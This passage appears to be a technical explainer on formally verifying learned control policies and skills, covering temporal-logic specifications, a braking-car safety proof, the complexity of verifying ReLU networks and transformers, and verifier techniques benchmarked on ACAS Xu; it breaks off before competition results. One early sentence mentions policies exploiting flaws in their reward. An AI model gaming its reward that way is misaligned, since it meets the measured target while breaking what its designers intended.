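# Verifying Learned Policies and Skills: Proof, Testing and Runtime Monitoring

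## Learned policies, skills and what a proof of correctness shows

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat's policy might be to heat below 19 °C and otherwise do nothing. A driving policy takes in distances and speeds, or camera images, and returns an acceleration and a steering angle. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or a system can learn one through training. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical weights that a training program adjusts. Verifying a policy means establishing that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

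Each action a policy takes changes what it observes next. A car that brakes late, for example, is closer to the obstacle at its next reading. The policy and its environment form a closed loop, and most of the properties people care about, such as never crashing, belong to the loop rather than to the policy alone.

Training takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, in a simulator or in the world, and receives a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to favour actions that earned more reward. Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, and its simplest version trains the network to output what the demonstrator did in the same situation. Neither method requires anyone to specify what must never happen. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe two common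 failures, in which a policy exploits a flaw in its reward or fits its demonstrations too closely and fails elsewhere. A policy can therefore score highly in training and still break the requirement that its designers had in mind.

### Skills and the forms they take

A skill is a reusable policy or program for one sub-task, such as grasping a cup, that a larger system can call. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts. For the cup, these would be a condition for starting (a cup is in view and within reach), the policy that moves the arm, a condition for stopping (the gripper holds the cup, or ten seconds have passed), and an interface through which other programs call the skill and get a result. The first three parts mirror the "options" of reinforcement learning, an older formalism for actions that last many steps.

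A verifier also has to check the extra parts. An arm policy can handle every cup within reach correctly and still break one if the starting condition allows it to run on a cup that is out of reach at the far edge of the table.

Skills today come as network weights, program code, or written instructions that a language model carries out, and mixtures are common. *SkillNet* (2026) describes a skill as a folder built around an instruction file, which an agent follows, running any code the folder includes. A skill's form determines which checks are possible. Jiang and colleagues observe that code allows unit tests, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and execution in a sealed-off environment. Instructions in plain language leave room for interpretation, and weights are hard to inspect. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates the skills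 of language-model agents as only partly verifiable before use, but rates fixed workflows and tools with typed interfaces as verifiable.

### Specifications

The simplest specification constrains one decision by requiring that, for all inputs in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For a driving policy, it might be "at 20 m/s, for every gap between 0 and 40 m, the output is full braking". This specification does not involve time or physics, so a verifier needs only the policy to check it. However, it does not cover anything that happens after the decision.

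Requirements on whole runs need a language for time, and the standard choice is temporal logic. A run is a sequence of states. "Always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step; "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step. The operators nest, so "always eventually p" means that p keeps coming true, infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must visit two offices again and again, must never be in the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", this becomes

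□◇ office1 ∧ □◇ office2 ∧ □(busy → ¬conference) ∧ ◇ breakroom.

A variant called signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits, as in "for the next ten seconds, the gap stays above half a metre". It also gives a number for how much a run meets or misses the requirement by.

The conference-room clause is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen. If the robot enters the busy room at step 26, those 26 steps are enough to show a violation. The break-room clause is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. No finite run can show a violation, because a robot that has not reached the break room after a thousand steps may still go there later. With a deadline of a thousand steps, the break-room clause becomes a safety property, because a run of that length can show that the robot missed the deadline.

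Anyone reading a claim that a policy is "proved safe" should keep the two apart. A parked car satisfies "never hit anything" for ever.

Manganaris and colleagues compare methods using a general form for proofs about a policy in its environment: for every starting state in a set I, every run that the policy produces in the environment satisfies the specification φ. A claim of verification is hard to assess if it is vague about the starting states, the policy, the environment or φ.

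### Proof, testing and monitoring

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a system or find a counterexample, which is an input or run that violates the specification. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every question in its scope given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be useful, but it will answer "unknown" to some questions, and some of its apparent counterexamples will come from its own approximations. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives an example from a neural network that advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft. In one scenario, approximation alone produced spurious counterexamples, but an exact check discarded them and the scenario turned out to be safe.

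A proof covers every run of a model, including runs that nobody thought to try. For a system with finitely many states, a model checker can explore every execution. Proofs about continuous motion usually rely on a mathematical argument such as induction. Both methods assume an environment model, the equations or rules for how the world responds, and their conclusions hold in the real world only to the extent that this model matches it.

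Testing can prove that a policy fails, because one failing run is enough, but passing runs don't show that untried runs are safe. Random sampling can, however, support a statistical statement about how often failures occur. Falsification is a form of testing that searches deliberately for a violating run, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A policy can do well in tests and still be unsafe in many situations. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind, and it did very well on average. Verification then showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, under gusts that were unlikely but possible.

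A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when a condition is met. Its main advantage over a proof is that it uses real sensor readings. However, it only has information about the current run up to the present moment. It can report a violation of a safety property or block an action that would cause one, but it cannot show whether future runs will satisfy the property, and it can never detect a violation of a pure liveness property.

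### A car braking for a fixed obstacle

A small example shows the dependence on a model. A car drives straight towards a fixed obstacle at speed v, with a gap of d metres between them. Full braking decelerates the car at b = 5 m/s², its greatest acceleration is a = 2 m/s², and it never reverses. Every T = 0.1 s the controller picks an acceleration, which the car holds until the next decision. The specification is that the car never passes the obstacle's position and is at rest if it reaches it.

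Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The hand-written rule is to brake fully unless

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms on the right are the distance the car covers in one more period at maximum acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s the car would travel 2.01 m, reach 20.2 m/s and need another 40.80 m to stop, so the controller brakes unless the gap is at least 42.81 m. If the gap is large enough, the controller may choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s², based on comfort or the timetable.

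The proof uses induction over control periods to show that the margin m = d − v²/(2b), the gap minus the stopping distance, never drops below zero. This claim is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every step preserves it.

We have to assume that the car starts with m ≥ 0, because no controller can stop the car in time if it is already too close.

During a period of full braking, the gap shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at rate vb/b, which is also v, so the two changes cancel and m stays constant. Once the car has stopped, nothing changes.

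Consider a period in which the test passed, and suppose first that the car uses its greatest acceleration. At the end of the period, its margin m equals the left side of the test minus the right side, so m is zero or more. The gap shrinks and the stopping distance grows throughout the period, so m was at least as large at every earlier instant. With any lower acceleration, the car has covered no more ground and is going no faster at each instant, so its margin is at least as large as it would be under the greatest acceleration.

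So m ≥ 0 at all times, which means that d ≥ v²/(2b) ≥ 0 and that d can reach zero only if v is also zero. The argument holds for trips of any length and for every starting state with m ≥ 0, which no number of test drives could establish.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) proves a rule of this form, with the same invariant, in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof keeps the braking strength, acceleration limit and control period as symbols, so it covers every positive value of each.

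Selvaraj and colleagues also tried to improve the rule above, which assumes that the car will accelerate as hard as it can, by using the acceleration the car is about to apply instead. The new formula is wrong when the car stops partway through a control period. For example, if the period is 1 s and a car moving at 1 m/s is about to brake gently, at 2 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 0.10 m, but the car needs 0.25 m to stop. The formula treats the car as if it stopped after half a second and then rolled backwards for the other half. With a gap of 0.20 m, the test passes and the car hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. Selvaraj and colleagues repaired the formula by adding a separate case for a car that stops partway through a period. They also point out that the faulty version can be proved correct if the model includes only the states reached after exactly one full period.

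This is a general hazard. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a braking controller that is faulty despite a valid proof. The environment model excludes every run in which the obstacle is closer than the car's braking distance, and it applies this assumption again in each control cycle. The controller can therefore drive too close to the obstacle, and the model then moves the obstacle far enough away to satisfy the assumption. In this section's example, the obstacle stays still and the assumption applies only once, at the start.

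Changing the environment also changes the theorem. For ground robots among moving obstacles, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds the term Vv/b to the invariant, to cover the distance an obstacle with top speed V can travel while the robot brakes. With the car's numbers, a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s adds 6 m to the 40 m. The proof for fixed obstacles is still correct, but it does not apply to that pedestrian.

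### What is left when a network replaces the rule

Suppose a network trained to drive smoothly replaces the hand-written rule, receiving d and v and returning an acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². Most of the proof still holds. Full braking still preserves the margin, a passed test still guarantees a non-negative margin one period later, and m ≥ 0 still rules out a collision, because these steps depend only on physics and algebra. But the proof no longer shows that every period is either one of full braking or one in which the test passed, a step that seemed too trivial to mention when it could be read directly from the rule.

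The remaining task is to prove that, for all v ≥ 0 and all d ≥ v²/(2b), either the network's output is exactly −5 or d passes the test. This condition applies to a single decision and does not involve time. Teuber and colleagues show that the exchange works in general. Suppose a set of permitted actions has been proved safe, and a sound verifier finds no state within the invariant where the network's action falls outside that set. The network then inherits the safety guarantee, with no limit on time.

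The condition is strict. When a moving car's margin is zero, even an output of −4.99 fails, because anything short of full braking reduces the margin. But a violation does not always mean a crash. At 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, the rule requires full braking. A network that brakes at 3 m/s² violates the rule but still has a margin of about 0.2 m one period later. Such a counterexample shows that the old proof does not cover the network, though a proof that permits a wider set of actions might.

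Teuber and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a car closes in on another that drives at constant speed. Proving a network safe or listing every region of counterexamples took them between 47 and 300 seconds. The largest network they verified in any case study had 270 ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x).

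## Why a trained policy is harder to verify than written code

The networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have a few hundred ReLUs, far too few to drive from camera images. Proofs about written code can cover much larger systems. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published one for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that the C code always behaves as its specification requires, provided that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code work correctly.

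Five differences between trained policies and written code might explain this gap. A trained policy may have no specification to check it against, its weights have no readable structure, and its computation can be enormous. The policy also influences its own later inputs, and each retraining produces a new network to verify. Some of these differences matter much more than others, and some also apply to hand-written controllers.

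### The missing specification

Part of a program's specification often comes from the programming language. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the six properties that the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual comparison of automatic verifiers, uses for C programs. A program must never call a given function, must use memory correctly, must free the memory it allocates, must not overflow signed integers, must not contain data races between threads, and must terminate. Except for the choice of forbidden function, these properties don't depend on what the program is for.

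An image classifier has no such ready-made requirements. It is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs, but a proof needs a mathematical statement of which images show a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write that down would probably not need the network. A driving policy that must brake for pedestrians has the same problem. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, and no known formula picks out the lists that show a pedestrian. A second trained network could serve as the definition, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both might miss a pedestrian in a dark coat.

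Some requirements are hard to formalise even without cameras. Human drivers, for example, must avoid erratic behaviour and actions that other drivers would not expect. These rules matter for safety, but it is unclear what formula would express them. By contrast, *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) gives the example of a rule that translates directly into arithmetic, which is that civil aircraft must keep 1,000 feet of vertical and 5 nautical miles of horizontal separation.

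Verifiers often settle for a weaker property that can be written as a formula. Bollig mentions robustness, which requires that small changes to an image do not entirely change its classification, and fairness, which requires that a network ignore sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. A typical robustness proof covers only images very close to one that a person has labelled, so it provides no information about a street scene unlike any of the labelled images.

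For a policy that works from images, the lack of a specification can prevent a proof before any computation starts, so a faster verifier would not help. But if the policy receives only a few measured quantities, a complete specification may be possible. The specification for the braking car, for example, needs only the gap d and the speed v. An engineer can know exactly what counts as a collision and still choose to train the policy, because smooth driving is harder to program than to judge.

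The specification gap comes from the task rather than from training. A hand-written pedestrian detector would have no better specification than a trained one. The gap affects learned policies more because engineers often use training for tasks they cannot specify.

### No structure for a proof to follow

A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to believe it works, and can state that reason as a loop invariant. A function can have a contract, which states what the function requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. A verifier checks the function's code against the contract once and relies only on the contract at each call, which breaks a large proof into many small ones.

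Weights offer nothing comparable. Bollig sets two tiny networks side by side, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms together always equal x₂, and the first adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. The output is therefore the larger of the two inputs, and these two sentences prove it for all real numbers. The second network computes

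0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

Bollig lists its output as 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), which look like approximations of the maximum. For (−3, −2), however, all three ReLUs return 0 and the output is 0.07, although the larger input is −2. A reader has to try negative numbers or work through the cases to discover this, and can't point to any one line of the formula as the mistake.

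The lack of structure hardly matters in a network with three ReLUs, because a computer can go through all eight on/off combinations, but it matters in a large network. When a software proof becomes too hard for automatic tools, a person can supply an invariant or divide the program differently. Nobody can do this for a large trained network without first extracting a readable rule from it, so the proof depends entirely on computation. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also appears to limit confidence in them.

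### The cost of computing an answer

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard theorem about this computation. The theorem concerns the problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. To verify a property, one chooses inequalities that describe a violation, so that any solution is a counterexample.

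Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast method for finding solutions would also yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT is a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D),

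and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every bracket true. 3-SAT is itself NP-complete. If every such formula translates quickly into a question about a network, then the network problem must be at least as hard. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the translation works as follows:

- "Not A" becomes 1 − a.
- A bracket with entries p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU keeps the result at 1 when several entries are true.
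- The output is the sum of the brackets. For the formula above, it equals 3 exactly when all three brackets are true.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part that forces each input to one end or the other. The part that Katz and colleagues used does not do this. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that it lets intermediate values through. The consequence is drastic: with every input set to ½, each bracket receives 1.5 and returns 1, so the published construction would report a solution for every formula, including those that have none. Sälzer and Lange's replacement is

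ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The output conditions require it to be zero for every input, and the theorem stands.

They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues suggested running the network on the proposed input, but did not rule out that every solution has too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs pass their input on and which return 0. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, quickly finds a solution or shows that the pattern allows none.

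The difficulty therefore comes from the number of patterns. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

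But many practical questions are easier to answer than 10⁹⁰ suggests. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs, and they proved several properties of the aircraft networks. One is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. The braking policy has two, gap and speed, so in a network with one hidden layer each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of those inputs. With 300 ReLUs, the lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, which a computer can check one by one. More layers or inputs add regions. If a layer has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, as it easily does with a camera image, all 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns may be possible.

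### Transformers and unlimited input

Language models and many newer robot policies use transformers, networks that process a sequence of symbols by letting each position draw on information from others. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given transformer accepts at least one sequence. Many verification tasks involve this question. For example, checking that a transformer accepts only messages in which a permitted value follows each key means checking whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

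For an idealised transformer with unlimited numerical precision, the question is provably undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It rules out a verifier that is automatic, sound and complete, but still allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable. For sequences of at most n symbols, it is NP-complete if running time is measured against n, and NEXPTIME-complete if running time is measured against the number of digits in n. Even checking a proposed solution to a NEXPTIME-complete problem may take exponential time. The problem is also decidable for transformers that use fixed-width numbers, as real computers do, but it is NEXPTIME-hard for some of them.

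*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that verification is even harder for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, and under standard assumptions every algorithm for this needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Checking whether two of them are equivalent is equally hard.

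A transformer can be hard to verify because even a small one can count to very large numbers. One whose size grows only moderately with N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which for N = 10 is a number with 309 digits. The shortest sequence that a transformer accepts can be about that long, so checking every shorter sequence would find none that it accepts.

No real policy processes a sequence that long. The bounded result of Sälzer and colleagues covers transformers with a fixed input limit, so verifying them is decidable in principle. Undecidability becomes relevant when a policy's memory has no fixed limit. Bollig's lecture notes include an undecidability result for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) gives one for a newer family of sequence models.

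### Errors that feed back

All these results concern a single pass through a network. In a closed loop, errors can also build up from one decision to the next.

Suppose the network in the braking example applies 4.9 m/s² where full braking would be 5. At 20 m/s, one such decision adds only 4 cm to the stopping distance. If the network repeats the error in all of the about 41 decisions it makes before the car stops, the car needs 40.8 m instead of 40. If the gap was exactly 40 m at the start, the car hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s.

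The problem is more serious in imitation learning, because an error can take the policy into states that its demonstrations never covered. Assume that the policy errs with probability ε at each step in familiar states, and that after its first error it errs at every remaining step. If the first error occurs at step t of a T-step run, the policy makes T − t + 1 errors. The expected number of errors is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), or roughly εT²/2, compared with εT if errors did not affect later inputs. With an error rate of one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, the policy makes about 5 errors per run instead of 0.1. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound for imitation learning in 2010 that also grows with T².

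This is a worst case, and a policy that recovers from small errors does much better. But it shows why a low error rate on recorded demonstrations is poor evidence of how a policy will perform in closed loop. Most learning methods assume that inputs after deployment follow the same distribution as the training data. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that this is never quite true, and a policy's own actions can move its inputs further from the training distribution as a run goes on.

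Proofs are also harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes closed-loop verification as often more difficult than checking a network's inputs and outputs alone. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that even when the environment is linear and the controller is a ReLU network, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system is stable, meaning that it settles down from any starting state.

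However, the same theorem also affects hand-written controllers, so training is not the cause of the problem. The proof builds on an older result about systems that multiply their state by a matrix at each step and then clamp every number to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLUs can build this clamp, since ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 returns x within the range and the nearest limit outside it. Engineers also clamp the signals of hand-written controllers, because motors and brakes have limits.

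Feedback thus makes policies harder to verify than classifiers, but it accounts for less of the difference between learned and hand-written policies. Training adds the problem of unfamiliar states. The hand-written braking rule applies the same formula at every gap and speed, but nobody chose the network's output in states that the training data left out.

### Proofs that lapse after retraining

A programmer who corrects one function can often re-prove that function against its old contract and leave the rest of the proof alone. But a training step usually changes every weight that isn't frozen. A proof about a network is based on specific weight values, so it no longer applies once they change.

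Van Wesel and Goodloe argue that a trained algorithm is harder to verify than a classical one because its properties depend partly on the examples it learned from, not just on the algorithm itself. Noise from a faulty sensor during training can affect every output the system later produces. The problem is most severe for a system that keeps learning after deployment, because each update can invalidate the proof while the system is running.

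Replacing a lost proof may take less work than it seems. In the braking example, only the condition on single decisions has to be checked again. For a network of the size Teuber and colleagues verified, this takes a few minutes of computer time and little human work. But changes to code sometimes affect much more than one function. Klein and colleagues reported that one change to seL4 touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-prove, because it interfered with assumptions throughout the kernel.

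A more lasting difference is that networks are harder to repair. When a verifier finds a counterexample in a program, the programmer can look for the faulty line and work out what else depends on it. The usual remedy for a network is to add the counterexample to the training data and retrain it. This may remove the failure but create another, and repeating the process is not guaranteed to eventually produce a network that passes.

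### Whether code is really easier

In computability theory, written code is harder to verify than a trained policy. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, an algorithm that could always decide whether a program ever outputs 7 could also decide whether any program P finishes. It would only have to check a new program that runs P, discards its output and then outputs 7. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes.

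A feedforward ReLU network has no loops or pointers and finishes after a fixed number of operations. An algorithm can settle any question about linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, if necessary by trying every on-off pattern of its units. Bollig extends this to a specification language based on linear real arithmetic, a decidable logic of real numbers with addition and comparison. According to *Verisig* (2018), the problem is also decidable for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units built from the exponential function, but for deeper networks of these units, decidability depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

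The argument is correct about decidability, but it compares networks without loops to programs with them, so the difference comes from the loops rather than from training. A network of 300 ReLUs can be written as a C program with 300 if-statements and no loop, and verifying that program is exactly as hard as verifying the network. Verification can also become undecidable for a network that has unlimited memory or runs in a closed loop with its environment.

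Rice's theorem also concerns all possible programs, while people mostly verify programs written to be understood. At SV-COMP 2026, Beyer and Strejček's team ran 61 verifiers for C on a set of 36,402 tasks, up from 33,353 the year before. Each run had at most 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. The tasks include Linux device drivers, standard command-line tools and an Intel security module. A verifier gains 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

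These numbers overstate code's advantage, because most of the competition's properties would be trivial for a feedforward network, which always terminates and has no pointers to misuse. People want to know whether a policy does the right thing, and proving that takes a lot of work for code too. Klein and colleagues needed about 200,000 lines of proof for the seL4 kernel, some 23 for every line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with a little over two for writing the kernel. Of those 20, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest mainly into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

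By that standard, a small network with a few measured inputs and a written safety condition is no harder to verify than code, and may well be easier, since its verification is mostly automated. Two other groups of trained policies are harder to verify. Policies that work from images often lack a specification of what they should do, and neither computing power nor labour makes up for that. Large networks lack parts that people could reason about separately. Twenty person-years were enough for seL4 because its developers could find invariants and divide the work, but it is unclear how the same team would use that time to verify a network with a few million weights.

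## Proving a property of a single decision

The car's safety proof applies to the braking network from the first section if the network brakes fully whenever the gap fails the test. This condition concerns a single pass through the network, as do most properties that verifiers can prove automatically today. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call proving such properties step-wise verification and consider it the most mature way to verify reinforcement learning policies.

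The user supplies a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and the verifier must determine whether any x in X gives an f(x) in Y. Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains all sensor readings within the sensors' margin of error for this situation. The network scores three actions, forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. Y therefore contains the outputs with y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂.

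Most current verifiers follow roughly these steps:

1. Run the network on sample inputs from X and adjust them to push the output towards Y. If an output lands in Y, the property is violated.
2. Otherwise, compute guaranteed limits on the outputs for all of X. If no output within these limits lies in Y, the property is proved.
3. If the limits are too loose to decide, split the problem into parts and repeat the steps on each part.
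4. Stop when every part is proved, when one part yields a counterexample, or when time runs out.

A verifier returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". Many tools print "unsat" for "proved" and "sat" for "violated", which is easy to misread. The words refer to the search for a counterexample, so "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. A timeout is not evidence for or against the property.

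### ACAS Xu

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft on which Katz and colleagues tried their verifier. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ to it, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

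Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Three of them are as follows, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

- **Property 1.** If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The input region is ρ ≥ 55,948, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60.
- **Property 3.** If the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards one's own, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The region is 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.
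- **Property 4.** The same holds if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying away more slowly. The region is 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1,000 and 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800.

A counterexample to Property 3 is an input in the property's region whose "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four scores. These conditions are all linear inequalities, the form verifiers handle best.

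The inequalities also show how little each property covers. For example, a proof of Property 3 doesn't apply when the two aircraft are 1,400 feet apart. The properties also don't cover what happens after the aircraft turns, and these networks can still steer aircraft into collisions when they run in closed loop.

### Solving a small example exactly

A network with a single ReLU is enough to show how the main methods work. Let

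y = (x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The property is true. As x goes from −1 to 0, y rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes on to 1, y falls back to 0.

One exact method is SMT solving (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines arithmetic with logical case analysis. Write r for the output of the ReLU. The solver looks for numbers that satisfy −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = x + 1 − 2r, y > 1.5 and r = ReLU(x). Only the last condition is not linear. The verifier of Katz and colleagues sets it aside at first and solves the rest, which might give x = 1, r = 0 and y = 2. It then tries to repair the mismatch between x and r. When repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into the two cases that a ReLU allows:

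- If x ≤ 0, then r = 0 and y = x + 1, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 0, then r = x and y = 1 − x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows y > 1.5, so the property is proved.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable z that can only be 0 or 1. The conditions

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ z and r ≤ x + 1 − z

force r = 0 when z = 0 and r = x when z = 1. A general-purpose optimiser can then look for the largest possible y, which is 1. The constant 1 in the fourth condition comes from the lower limit on x. For a ReLU deep inside a network, the verifier first has to work out limits on its input, and tighter limits usually make the optimiser's job easier.

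Both methods are complete, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU, and the problem is NP-complete.

### Bounds from straight lines

Bound propagation avoids the case analysis by carrying upper and lower limits through the network. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, treats each term separately. In the example, x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and −2·ReLU(x) lies between −2 and 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5. In fact y cannot reach 2, because x would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 or less in the second.

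Linear relaxation keeps track of the fact that both terms contain the same x. It replaces the ReLU with a straight line that never lies above it. For any α between 0 and 1, αx is such a line. If x is positive, then αx ≤ x, and if x is negative, then αx ≤ 0. Since the example subtracts the ReLU, a lower limit on the ReLU gives an upper limit on y:

y ≤ (x + 1) − 2αx = 1 + (1 − 2α)x.

Between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 1 + |1 − 2α|. With α = 0, this bound is 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5, it is 1, the exact maximum. Any α from 0.25 to 0.75 proves the property.

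To find a lower limit on y, the verifier needs a line that never lies below the ReLU. Between −1 and 1, the best choice is (x + 1)/2, which gives y ≥ 0. This limit is also exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −2.

In a large network, each ReLU can have its own α, which the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor choice can stop the verifier from finding a proof but cannot make it accept a false one.

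Only ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative need the lines. If the limits show that a ReLU's input is always positive, or always negative, the ReLU is already linear and causes no loss of precision. A small input region usually leaves few ReLUs undecided. This is one reason it is much easier to prove that a network tolerates tiny changes to an image than to prove something about all images.

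Errors from the remaining ReLUs add up from layer to layer. *(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) calls the guarantees from existing relaxations overly conservative, including those from semidefinite programming, which also constrains products of variables. The paper's tighter relaxation often matched the exact answer in experiments.

### Branch and bound

If the limits are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives the same two cases as exact solving, y = x + 1 on the left and y = 1 − x on the right, and y is at most 1 in both. This method, called branch and bound, starts with limits that are quick to compute and splits only where they are too loose, so it may never have to consider most of the cases.

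A verifier can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. In the example, splitting the inputs makes even interval arithmetic good enough, giving limits of 1 for x from −1 to 0, 1.5 from 0 to 0.5, and 1 from 0.5 to 1. Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five. But even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For image networks, verifiers therefore usually split on whether individual ReLUs are active.

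With enough splitting, the method becomes complete for ReLU networks, although it can take exponential time. Graphics processors can also speed it up by computing limits for many parts at once. On small policies for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, Marzari and colleagues found that bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

### What verifiers can settle

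The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The seventh edition was held in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say the competition aims to compare speed and scalability objectively, using standard file formats and having the organisers run every tool. The results below come from the sixth edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

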